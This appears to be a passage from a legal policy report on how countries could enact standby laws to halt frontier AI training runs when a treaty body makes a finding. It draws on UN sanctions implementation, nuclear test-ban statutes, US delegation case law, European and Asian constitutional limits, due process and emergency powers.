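The EU's powers come closest. They concern models placed on the EU market, and the Act largely excludes research and development before that point. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run. If a model already on the market posed a serious risk, the Commission could argue that pausing its further training was a reasonable way to reduce that risk. The company would challenge that argument, and a developer could avoid the issue by keeping its model off the EU market.

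An international finding could influence the Commission without binding it. The Act's panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the panel could rely on evidence from a foreign AI Safety Institute. The Commission may then test the model and decide what to do. This process is useful for sharing information, but it has too many discretionary steps for a halt that should begin within days.

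No federal statute expressly gives an official the power to stop a private training run. California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by banning the release, though not the training, of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California came closer to a power to halt training in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down a model fully, including its training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A state official would also have trouble stopping a data centre in another state, so the United States could not safely rely on state laws to meet a treaty duty.

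The current laws are more useful as sources of information. EU rules presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. A standby law could use these notices to identify the companies that would receive the first orders.

### What a standby statute would need

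A standby AI statute would be a trigger law, enacted now to take effect only when a named outside event occurs. Several American states wrote abortion bans of this type before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Drafters could take tested wording for parts of the statute from the test-ban laws and learn from those laws' problems when writing other parts.

- The statute has to name the trigger precisely, for example a written finding by a named body under a numbered article of the treaty. Some countries' sanctions laws already respond to UN Security Council decisions in this way. An official certificate that the body has made the finding, similar to the certificates in the British Act, would prevent a long trial over whether the trigger had occurred. The Australian backstop would then start the halt automatically, and the government could start it earlier if it chose.
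- One named authority should issue the orders, with a deputy who can act if the post is vacant. Its power should extend to data centre operators and cloud providers as well as developers, because the company that owns a model often rents the machines that train it.
- The duty should be to stop the computation by a stated hour and to keep the logs and the partly trained model for inspectors. A company should not be able to finish the run abroad. The British ban covers British companies anywhere in the world, and a halt law could do the same.
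- Ministers need a way to update the threshold without a new act. Section 13 of the British Act lets them amend it by order when the treaty changes. A technical change takes effect unless either house annuls it, while any other change needs a vote in both houses. If the treaty kept its threshold in a technical annex, a lower FLOP limit could follow the quicker route.
- Penalties have to be large enough to matter. A fine of $1 million would be trivial beside the cost of a frontier training run, so the law would need daily fines linked to revenue and personal liability for executives. The British Act makes a director guilty along with the company if the director consented to the offence or allowed it through neglect.
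- Courts need a role that does not suspend the order. The British Act bars any lawsuit that would delay an inspection until the inspection is over. A halt might last for years, so it could not fairly copy that rule. A better approach would keep the order in force while a designated court heard the company's challenge within a few weeks.
- Money has to be available before the trigger, since the authority needs staff who already know where the large clusters are. ASNO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Functions* describes this kind of work for the test ban, which requires its verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force. ASNO could do some of it before its Act applied because the government ran the equipment itself. An AI authority would need legal power over private companies from the beginning, so those provisions should start at once.
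- The legislature should review the law every year or two while it is dormant, checking its definitions and the authority it names. The Australian test-ban law requires an annual report, and that duty no longer waits for the treaty.

Expiry is the hardest provision to draft. Legislators may accept a halt law more readily if it lapses after ten years, but the treaty would not lapse with it, and the state would again owe a halt that its officials could not order. Canada's rule has the same danger, because a busy or hostile parliament can let a dormant law lapse by not voting. A safer design would require a vote to repeal the law and put the expiry date on the halt itself. Once triggered, the halt could run for six months at a time, and the legislature could renew it as long as the treaty body's finding stood. But if the legislature failed to renew it while the finding stood, the state would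 still be in breach of the treaty.

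## Domestic laws that apply UN Security Council sanctions automatically

The test-ban statutes have hardly ever operated, so they provide little evidence about speed. Sanctions laws provide better evidence because governments use them many times a year to turn UN Security Council decisions into duties for banks, traders and shipping companies.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of force, such as trade bans and asset freezes. Such a decision needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). States accepted the duty to carry out these decisions when they joined the UN, so a new sanctions resolution needs no ratification. But a bank in Chicago or Zurich has to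 freeze an account only if domestic law requires it to.

### Three ways to give a UN decision domestic effect

| Model | Example | Who has to act after the UN decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | United States, 1945 Act | The president, who may decline | Each step depends on domestic politics |
| List by reference | Switzerland since 2016, some Australian regulations | Nobody, if the UN only adds a name | New kinds of restriction still need new rules |
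| Temporary effect | United Kingdom, 2017 Act | The Treasury, and then the EU | The temporary rules soon lapse |

The American law is the United Nations Participation Act of 1945. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*, the president "may" apply Article 41 measures when the Council calls on the United States to do so, regardless of any other law. Malloy's *United Nations Participation Act (1945)* describes how presidents rarely used this power for decades, though it later became a significant basis for American sanctions.

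Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) was an early test. The Council imposed mandatory sanctions on its white-minority government on 16 December 1966 and widened them on 29 May 1968. President Johnson issued the orders carrying them out, which CustomsMobile lists, on 5 January 1967 (20 days later) and 29 July 1968 (61 days later). In 1971 Congress let American companies import Rhodesian chrome despite the sanctions, and did not reverse this until 1977. President Carter lifted the American sanctions on 16 December 1979, five days before the Council ended its own.

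Since 4 March 2016, changes to the UN's lists of sanctioned people and companies have applied immediately in Switzerland. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, previously had to amend its own rules for every change, and it still has to do so when the UN creates a new kind of restriction, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained at the time. Liechtenstein also adopts the UN lists automatically, according to Stabsstelle FIU's *Newsletter "Internationale Sanktionen"* (2026). Some Australian regulations have the same effect because they require banks to freeze the assets of anyone the relevant UN committee names. Courts have limited automatic freezes elsewhere, notably in the Kadi case in the EU and the Ahmed case in Britain.

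The exception for new restrictions causes long delays. The Council tightened its sanctions on North Korea on 2 March 2016, and the Swiss rules took effect 77 days later, on 18 May, according to Mondaq's *Tighter Sanctions Against North Korea* (2016). The Council tightened the sanctions again on 30 November 2016, and the Swiss government (2017) reported that it amended its rules on 22 February 2017, 84 days later.

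In 2017, the United Kingdom relied on EU regulations for most financial sanctions. The EU had to change these regulations after each UN decision, and the delay gave listed people time to move money. Section 152 of the Policing and Crime Act 2017, *Implementation of UN financial sanctions Resolutions* (2018), let the Treasury make temporary regulations as soon as the Security Council adopted a resolution. These lapsed when the EU's regulation took effect or after a fixed period of up to 30 days, whichever came first. Other sections covered temporary listing. Parliament removed all these sections with effect from 27 May 2021, as the text of the *Policing and Crime Act 2017* records, because Britain had left the EU and had its own sanctions law.

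Under the British model, a minister could halt AI training runs as soon as a treaty body made a finding, while the legislature considered a permanent rule. But Britain could rely on the EU's regulation after its temporary measure. If no permanent rule followed a halt order, developers could resume training on the thirty-first day.

### How quickly freezes take effect

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, asks countries to freeze the assets of UN-listed people "without delay". *Recommendation 6*, published by FATF's Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, contains the full standard. A financial rulebook reproduced in Thomson Reuters' *Without delay* defines the phrase as ideally within hours of the UN's decision.

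According to Rietbroek's summary for sanctions professionals, the FATF reported in April 2022 that most countries were ineffective at freezing terrorist assets and on average took too long to put UN listings into domestic law. RUSI, a London defence think tank, reviewed the FATF's country evaluations on sanctions against weapons proliferation. It found that a fifth of the countries did not meet the "without delay" requirement, almost ten years after the FATF had added such sanctions to its standards, and that half had low ratings for effectiveness.

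Switzerland is one of the quicker countries. Changes to the UN list of people linked to ISIL and al-Qaida apply in Swiss law immediately, but banks rely on a government database that officials have to update. Notices to financial firms show how long the updates take. After the UN's decision of 16 June 2025, officials took two days, according to VQF (2025), a Swiss supervisory body for financial firms. They took three days over a weekend in August and four days in October. They took one day after the decision of 6 November, as FINMA's *Aktualisierte Sanktionsmeldung* (2025) shows, and one day for each of the two changes in late March 2026 (26 and 30 March). The average delay across these six updates is two days.

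Japan has no automatic rule of this kind and adds each name by ministerial notice. It added two people to its terrorism list on 27 March 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Addition of Two Individuals to the Designated List for Asset Freezing* (2026). That was one day after the UN's decision and the same day Switzerland updated its database. This suggests that a well-practised ministry can apply sanctions as quickly as an automatic rule would.

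### A drug law tied to treaties

American drug law is stricter than the 1945 sanctions law. Under 21 U.S.C. 811(d)(1), if a treaty in force on 27 October 1970 requires the United States to control a drug, the attorney general "shall issue an order" controlling it. The attorney general can do this without the usual procedures or the usual findings about abuse, public health and dependence. One of these treaties is the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, whose lists a UN commission in Vienna can extend by vote. Such a vote can therefore oblige the attorney general to restrict a drug without any action by Congress. Pennington and Zorn (2023) argue in *The Controlled Substances Act* that this is an unconstitutional transfer of power.

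The duty still leaves the attorney general some discretion to choose which of the law's five schedules best carries out the treaty. In the 1970s the government relied on this provision to resist a petition to loosen its controls on marijuana, an argument set out in a US Justice Department opinion. A federal appeals court, in an opinion published by Justia, called the provision only "a limited exception" to the normal procedures and required the government to get the health department's advice on the choices that the treaty left open.

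The 1970 date excludes later treaties, so Congress had to write separate, more cautious rules for the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. If the normal process would miss the treaty's deadline, the attorney general must invite public comment and then issue a temporary order under one of the two least restrictive schedules, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

A halt law could copy the word "shall", which removes the choice presidents have under the 1945 Act. But the marijuana case suggests that if the law leaves an official any choice, such as which runs count as dangerous, a court may require the official to make that choice through the ordinary procedure.

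### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and provided for lifting its sanctions, but it kept a way to restore them, which diplomats called snapback. If a participant in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old sanctions would apply again unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Russia and China could not block the sanctions, because any other permanent member could veto that resolution.

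France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. HSF Kramer's *The snapback of sanctions on Iran* explains that they could have withdrawn it during the next 30 days, but talks with Iran failed.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | The three European governments notify the Council | 0 |
| 19 September | The Council fails to adopt a resolution continuing the relief | 22 |
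| 26 September | The Council rejects a Chinese and Russian draft that would delay the sanctions for six months | 29 |
| 28 September | Six resolutions apply again from midnight GMT, and Japan's foreign ministry issues a notice naming the targets | 31 |
| 29 September | EU asset freezes take effect, and Japan and the UK announce measures | 32 |
| 30 September | EU trade restrictions take effect | 33 |
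| 1 October | The UK restores 121 UN listings and its trade rules take effect | 34 |
| 20 October | Switzerland adopts the restored UN listings | 53 |
| 12 December | Switzerland's full set of rules takes effect | 106 |

Japan's foreign ministry designated 78 organisations and 43 people on the Sunday the UN sanctions on Iran returned, according to the economy ministry's announcement *Measures Based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (METI, 2025). The Council of the EU described the UN measures as "automatically transposed into EU law", as quoted by Chambers. In practice, the EU adopted six legal acts, four of which took effect on 29 September, according to Steptoe's *The EU reimposes nuclear-related sanctions on Iran* (2025). The six acts also restored sanctions that the EU had imposed on its own before the nuclear deal.

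The British rules already applied UN listings automatically, but only those made under resolution 2231, whereas the restored listings came under resolution 1737 of 2006. Ministers signed a correction on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 October, according to the UK government's *The Iran (Sanctions) (Nuclear) (EU Exit) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The new clause covers each person "for the time being named" by the UN under resolution 1737, so later additions will apply automatically. Parliament did not have to approve the correction before it took effect, and parliamentary scrutiny ended only on 21 November, according to UK Parliament's *Iran (Sanctions) (Nuclear) (EU Exit) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025).

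Switzerland was the slowest of the four despite its automatic rule. The economics ministry had to adopt the restored listings, which it did 22 days after the UN measures returned. The full rules took 75 days, about as long as in the two North Korean cases, because the government rewrote the whole ordinance and added restrictions on raw materials, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Total revision of the Ordinance on Measures against the Islamic Republic* (2025).

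The restored list was also out of date. *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (UK government, 2025) names Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian general whom the United States killed in January 2020, and the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed that November. This did no harm, but a dormant halt treaty that named developers or data centres in an annex would also be out of date after ten years, and the omission of newer ones would matter.

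Some business could also continue after the sanctions took legal effect. The EU let companies carry out some older energy contracts until 1 January 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Snapback of United Nations (UN), EU and UK sanctions on Iran*. Britain issued four general licences that let companies wind down certain transactions and support a gas project in Azerbaijan, as Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3* (2025) describes. Its regulations also had to address contracts that companies had made lawfully while the sanctions were lifted. The government updated its official guidance for companies only on 6 November, more than five weeks after the rules took effect, according to the change log for the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Iran nuclear sanctions* (2025).

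All these delays are much shorter than the time the Europeans took to give notice. They waited more than six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limit on enriched uranium in July 2019, partly because they hoped to save the deal. Their right to restore the sanctions would have ended on 18 October 2025, and that deadline probably did more to force a decision than any single breach.

### Who can start the clock, and who accepts the result

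The Trump administration had already tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after it took the United States out of the deal. It argued that resolution 2231 still listed the country as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and when the administration declared the sanctions restored that September, the UN did not treat them as back in force.

In 2025 the UN spokesperson's office confirmed that the earlier sanctions resolutions on Iran applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, in a note reproduced in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *UK, France, and Germany Restore Sanctions Over Iran's Nuclear Deal Violations* reported that Russia and Iran called the restored sanctions "invalid". The *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) argued that Britain, France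 and Germany had misused the procedure for restoring sanctions and that resolution 2231 would end on schedule in October. China sided with Russia and Iran, and on 18 October all three jointly told the UN that the resolution had expired.

The reversed veto stopped Russia and China from blocking the legal trigger. Under the European interpretation, Article 25 then bound them to enforce the sanctions, whatever they thought of the procedure. But no court could make them do so, and China was buying most of Iran's exported oil.

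### What a training halt could borrow

The British wording that covers whoever the UN names "for the time being" is the best part to copy. A standby AI law could ban training a model, or supplying computing power for it, if the treaty body had listed the developer or the data centre. Officials would then only have to publish names, and a listing could bind companies within a day or two, as it does in Switzerland. The law should cover findings under both the treaty and any successor agreement, to avoid the mistake in the British regulations.

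Preparation mattered at least as much as having laws that apply sanctions automatically. The EU, Britain and Japan all needed new legal acts in 2025, but they had a month's notice and had enforced most of the same sanctions before 2016. Officials preparing for a halt could draft and rehearse the orders, but they would have no earlier halt to copy. They also could not rely on a month's notice, because a developer could use that time to finish a training run.

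Freezing assets is simpler than halting AI training, however. A bank compares its customers' names with a list and blocks any account that matches. To stop a training run, officials first have to know that it exists. They must then decide what counts as training, and whether that includes smaller adjustments to a finished model or work split between several sites. A bank also loses little by freezing a customer's account, while a developer would have to give up its own most valuable project. Cloud providers have less at stake in any one model, but some of the largest developers own their data centres.

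Existing sanctions powers would not be enough to enforce a halt to AI training, even if the Security Council ordered one. The US United Nations Participation Act of 1945 mainly covers economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals, so it would be a weak basis for stopping an American company from training a model in Texas on its own chips.

Disagreement between the great powers would also damage a halt more than it damages sanctions. An asset freeze enforced only by Europe, Japan and the United States still denies Iran the use of their banks, but a halt that China refused to apply would probably not last in the United States either. Reversing the veto would make it easier to trigger a halt over one government's objection, but that government would be the least likely to obey it.

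## Constitutional limits on obligations switched on from abroad

Switzerland and Britain let a UN committee decide whose accounts their banks must freeze. A standby AI statute would give a treaty body similar influence over companies with far more money at stake. Those companies' lawyers would ask whether a legislature may let an outside body decide when its law takes effect.

### American laws that wait for an event

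In 1810 Congress wanted the warring powers Britain and France to stop seizing American merchant ships. It reopened trade with both, but provided that if one ended its seizures and the other did not follow within three months, a lapsed trade ban would revive against the second. President Madison proclaimed in November that France had complied, and the ban on British goods revived the following February. Officials seized the cargo of the brig *Aurora*, which had sailed from Liverpool to New Orleans. Its owner argued that Congress had given the president its power to make law. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1813, holding that Congress could revive a law conditionally as well as outright.

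Madison's finding was probably wrong. He relied on a letter from the French foreign minister, and the French went on seizing American ships. The ruling did not depend on whether he was right, so a developer could not count on judges to correct a mistaken trigger.

The next important case, *Field v. Clark* (1892), concerned a tariff act that let sugar, coffee, tea and hides enter the country free of duty. If the president was satisfied that an exporting country placed unfair duties on American goods, he had "the power, and it shall be his duty" to suspend free entry, as quoted in Chest of Books' *Field v. Clark*. The U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress cannot delegate its legislative power to the president, but it upheld the clause because Congress had set the replacement duties itself and left him to determine whether the condition for suspension had been met. He still had to use some judgement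 in deciding which foreign duties were "unreasonable".

In *J. W. Hampton* (1928), the Court allowed the president to adjust tariffs to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. It held that Congress could delegate such decisions if the statute contained an "intelligible principle" to guide them. *Curtiss-Wright* (1936) is closer to a training halt because it concerned a ban on something companies did. Congress had made it a crime to sell arms to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were fighting over the Chaco region, if the president found, after consulting other governments in the Americas, that a ban might help restore peace. The Court upheld the law and gave Congress more room to delegate in foreign affairs.

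The U.S. Supreme Court has struck down a statute for delegating too much power only twice, both times in 1935, as the *Harvard Law Review* notes in its comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Critics had hoped for a third such ruling in the case itself, the Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate using figures from a private company. Six justices approved the arrangement and three dissented.

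The majority asked whether Congress had made clear the policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its power. It said Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will affect the whole economy than when the action is narrow and technical. A statute that let officials stop training whenever AI became "unsafe" would be open to challenge, while one that set a FLOP limit, named the treaty article and described the order would be much less vulnerable. The dissenters wanted a stricter rule for taxes, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a law in future.

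The FCC case also bears on the use of outside experts. The private company only gave advice, and the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget and could revise its figures. A rate takes effect if the FCC does not act within 14 days of publishing it. A halt law could likewise treat silence as approval, but a treaty body would not be subordinate to any American agency, so the ruling doesn't settle whether its findings could take effect that way.

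### When an international body makes the decision

The closest American case on treaty bodies concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned its production and consumption in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties permitted. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, including up to 7,659 tonnes of new production and consumption. They also said that each country should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amount without reducing it to account for the existing stockpile, whose size it declined to disclose.

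The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the agency to follow the Montreal Protocol. Because the Protocol let its parties set the terms of the exemption, the group said, their decisions bound the EPA. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the decisions were not law. If they were, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate. The judges avoided this constitutional problem by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation. They compared the case to a hypothetical treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and reasoned that nobody would think the agreement had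 changed American law.

A lawyer who had served on the US delegation in 2003 and 2004 objected, in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), that nobody at those meetings had suggested the decisions would entirely lack legal force. The decisions could bind the United States internationally even if American courts could not enforce them. The criticism is reasonable, but decisions that American courts could not enforce would be little help to officials trying to stop a training run.

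The ruling leaves room for Congress to give side agreements legal force, since the judges said they are not law "without congressional action". Both sides in the case accepted that these decisions differed from the Protocol's binding adjustments, which Congress had expressly included in the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol. Even so, after the parties adjusted the methyl bromide schedule in 1997, Congress passed its own instruction to the EPA, tied to the Protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998. American drug law also refers to treaties as of a fixed date. Congress seems more willing to adopt an international rule it has already seen than one that a foreign body may write later.

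The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned a president's attempt to give an international judgment domestic effect without legislation from Congress. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and that they were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to the judgment. José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, relied on both the judgment and the memorandum to seek review of his case.

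In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) nor the president's order to carry it out was enforceable domestic law, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's judgments, which the justices read as a promise of future action by the political branches. It is up to Congress to turn such a promise into domestic law. The president's order weakened his legal position because ratifying a treaty on the understanding that it has no domestic effect implicitly forbids him to give it that effect alone.

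A presidential certificate therefore cannot make up for the lack of a statute. If Congress has passed one, the certificate has much more legal force, because the president then acts with the power of both branches. The constitutionally safest statute would ban training above a stated limit once the president, after receiving the treaty body's finding, determined that the danger described in the statute existed. This closely follows *Field* and *Curtiss-Wright*. But the other countries would know that a president who can weigh the evidence again can also refuse to impose the ban.

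A stricter version would make the president certify only that the treaty body had made its finding by the required vote. A supporter could say that foreign acts have always served as triggers, since France's conduct revived the 1809 ban and foreign tariffs triggered the 1890 measure. An opponent would answer that France was deciding its own policy, whereas the treaty body would decide when Americans must stop work. That objection is weaker if Congress has written the whole ban and the body decides only when it starts, but much stronger if the body can also lower the FLOP limit, because it would then decide who breaks the law. No Supreme Court ruling settles the stricter version, but it seems more likely to survive than the Montreal decisions would have been.

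Congress has prepared for this uncertainty before. Under trade agreements with Canada and Mexico, panels with members from both countries in a dispute can review American anti-dumping duties, and US agencies must act on their decisions. If a court strikes down that requirement, US law authorises the president to accept the panels' decisions instead. A halt law could do the same, with the strict certificate as the main rule and the president's own finding as the backup.

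### The scholarly dispute over international delegation

Curtis Bradley, an American legal scholar, argued in 2003 that handing decisions to international bodies strains the Constitution's division of powers. Voters cannot remove the officials who make the decisions, and the Senate never sees the final rule. He thought a partial remedy was to presume that such decisions have no direct effect in American courts, which keeps Congress involved. The judges in the methyl bromide case took a similar approach.

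Oona Hathaway of Yale has defended delegation as a use of sovereignty, since a state chooses to accept it and gains commitments from others it could not get alone. Kristina Daugirdas of the University of Michigan has looked for an answer in ordinary administrative law. American agencies usually turn international decisions into domestic rules, which the public can comment on and challenge in court. Her approach works well for pesticides but poorly in an emergency, because a comment period of even a month would give developers time to finish a training run.

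Hathaway's point about consent is strongest when a dormant halt leaves only the timing open, because the legislature has then seen every other term. Bradley's objection grows stronger as the obligation ages, since few of the legislators who accepted a halt in 2027 might still hold office if a treaty body triggered it in 2040.

Congress could override the halt in any case. When opponents of the 1971 law allowing imports of Rhodesian chrome sued, the judges said that Congress can "denounce treaties if it sees fit to do so", and a concurring judge quoted that line in the methyl bromide case. This power answers some of Bradley's worry about accountability, but it also means that no wording can prevent a later Congress from overriding the halt.

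### What an old approval covers in other countries

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has twice considered how far a past parliamentary approval extends. In the early 1980s NATO stationed new American nuclear missiles in West Germany, and the American president would decide whether to fire them. The Greens argued that the government needed a new law before it could agree to the deployment. In December 1984 the court ruled against them, because parliament had already approved the treaties on the alliance and the presence of allied forces in the 1950s. It left the government wide freedom to run foreign and defence policy within those treaties.

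The second case followed NATO's new strategy of 1999, which extended the alliance's tasks to crises outside its members' territory. The left-wing PDS group in parliament argued this amounted to a new treaty. The court disagreed in November 2001, ruling that a government may help to develop a treaty without a fresh vote as long as it stays within the programme parliament approved and the treaty keeps its peaceful purpose.

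A halt that parliament had accepted in detail would fit within that limit more easily than NATO's new strategy did. But a treaty body that moved from restricting training runs to restricting ordinary commercial use of existing models could well exceed it. Germany would also need a domestic statute, because under its constitution a law that empowers ministers to make rules must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power.

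Irish courts are less accommodating. In December 1986 Raymond Crotty, an economist who opposed European integration, obtained a court order that stopped Ireland from ratifying the Single European Act, a treaty that extended the powers of the European Communities. The Supreme Court accepted most of the treaty, including more majority voting, because those parts did not change the essential scope or aims of the organisation Ireland had joined. By three votes to two, however, it objected to the part on foreign policy cooperation. That part mostly required consultation, but the majority held that the government could not bind itself to shape its foreign policy with other states.

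Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the government could not ratify the Single European Act without a constitutional amendment, because the treaty would limit the state's freedom to decide its own foreign policy. Ireland held a referendum that May, and the treaty entered into force for all twelve members on 1 July, six months late. In 2022 the same court ruled that Ireland could not ratify the EU's trade agreement with Canada under existing law, partly because Irish courts would have had to enforce tribunal awards almost automatically. A promise to obey a treaty body's finding might face both objections. Ireland hosts many large data centres, so drafters of a halt treaty would want it as a member, but they should not make its ratification a condition of entry into force.

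The Netherlands is the most open of these countries to such obligations. Article 92 of its constitution lets a treaty give lawmaking, executive and judicial powers to international organisations. Under Articles 93 and 94, suitably worded decisions of those organisations can bind people directly after publication and override conflicting Dutch statutes. Dutch courts may not review whether a treaty or an act of parliament is constitutional. A properly worded halt order could therefore bind a Dutch company without further legislation, though prosecutors would still need a statute creating the offence.

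Chinese law puts few obstacles in the way of an international finding. Courts cannot strike down legislation, and the 2023 Foreign Relations Law already lets the foreign ministry issue notices to carry out binding UN sanctions. People and organisations in China must obey these notices, and a halt law could copy the procedure. But the same law says that applying a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Officials could cite this clause to ignore a foreign finding, and no independent court would review their decision. The greater risk in China is therefore that the leadership never issues the notice, whereas American companies could delay a halt by suing.

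### What a halted developer could demand

Companies in Europe and Britain would probably accept parliament's power to pass a halt law but challenge how officials applied it. They would ask for what claimants sought in the sanctions cases.

In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered asset freezes that ministers had imposed under the United Nations Act 1946, which lets them make whatever orders seem necessary to carry out UN decisions. One order froze assets on reasonable suspicion, which went further than the UN had required. Another froze the assets of anyone on the UN's list, and people on it had no effective way to contest their listing. The judges quashed the first order and the relevant part of the second, because the act's general words did not authorise such serious interference with basic rights. About two weeks later, Parliament passed a temporary act to restore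 the suspicion-based freezes.

A halt law passed in advance would supply the clear words from Parliament that were missing in Britain. EU judges, however, can annul the legislation itself. The UN listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaida in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets without telling him why. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that a UN decision did not excuse the EU from respecting his rights to a defence and to a court hearing. It annulled the freeze but gave the EU up to three months to fix the problems. The EU sent him a summary of the reasons and listed him again, but the judges annulled that decision too. On the final appeal, in July 2013, they held that at least one of the stated reasons had to be backed by enough evidence, and none was. By then the UN had removed him from its list.

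The Court of Justice accepted that officials may freeze assets first and explain afterwards, since a warning would give the owners time to move the money. The same reasoning should cover an order to stop a training run. American judges have accepted a hearing after the event since at least 1908, when the Supreme Court let Chicago seize poultry that inspectors thought had gone bad. A state that automatically adopts a foreign finding must still hear a challenge afterwards. In the *Al-Dulimi* case (2016), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland because its courts had refused to check whether a UN sanctions listing was arbitrary.

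After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to keep its Biblis nuclear plant shut for three months. An administrative court ruled in 2013 that the order was unlawful, partly because the state had not given RWE a chance to respond. The emergency had seemed obvious to the public, but the Biblis reactors had not become more dangerous that week. An AI developer with a well-behaved model could make the same complaint if someone else's system triggered a halt.

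That complaint would be hard to answer under a treaty that stopped all large training runs at once. If the treaty body had found the danger in a rival's model, the halted company could not test the evidence without seeing the rival's secrets. Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, the evidence would concern the company's own model, so officials could share most of it with the company.

Whether a ban applies generally or to named developers also affects the right to a hearing. In 1915 the US Supreme Court held that a Denver landowner had no right to be heard on a tax increase that applied to the whole city. A ban on every training run above a threshold is a general rule like that tax increase, while a list of named developers looks more like the freeze on Kadi's assets. Lists are quicker to apply, as the sanctions laws show, but each listed company has a stronger claim to be given individual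 reasons.

Compensation would probably take longer to settle than the hearing. During the Second World War the American government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more useful mining, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing. Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the country's 2011 nuclear phase-out but required compensation for some wasted investments and lost production rights, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. A halt law that says in advance what the state will pay, perhaps limited to contracts signed before a certain date, would give judges less reason to suspend the order while they consider compensation.

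### Emergency powers if no law is ready

A government that needed to order a halt but had no law for it would look for an existing emergency power. The obvious candidate in the United States is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which presidents have used for most modern sanctions. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

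In the tariff ruling, the majority held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, but accepted that the act lets a president block imports or prohibit transactions. A training halt is a prohibition, so the ruling does not prevent one. The act's other conditions are a bigger obstacle. The president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes mainly from outside the United States, and can then act on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A ban on renting American chips to a foreign developer would fit these conditions, but a halt on a model that an American company trains at home on its own machines would fit them poorly, though government lawyers might cite foreign investors or suppliers as the foreign interest.

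Three of the six justices, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also held that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of such economic importance, even in an emergency. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case. The stricter rule therefore lacked a majority, but a president who used a sanctions law to shut down the country's leading AI companies would probably have to meet it.

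The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks more promising, since it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. But a reporting requirement is much easier to defend than an order to leave machines idle, and Congress has to keep renewing the act. The president's own constitutional powers are weaker still. When President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

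An order of doubtful legality can stay in force for a while. Lower courts ruled against the IEEPA tariffs but suspended their own decisions, so the tariffs remained in place until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Importers kept paying them for almost nine months after the first ruling. A halt to AI training might last as long if judges took the danger of continuing seriously, but they could equally decide that stopping a training run does more harm than a tariff, which the government can refund. Other countries would have to decide whether to keep their own companies' training halted while they waited for an American court.

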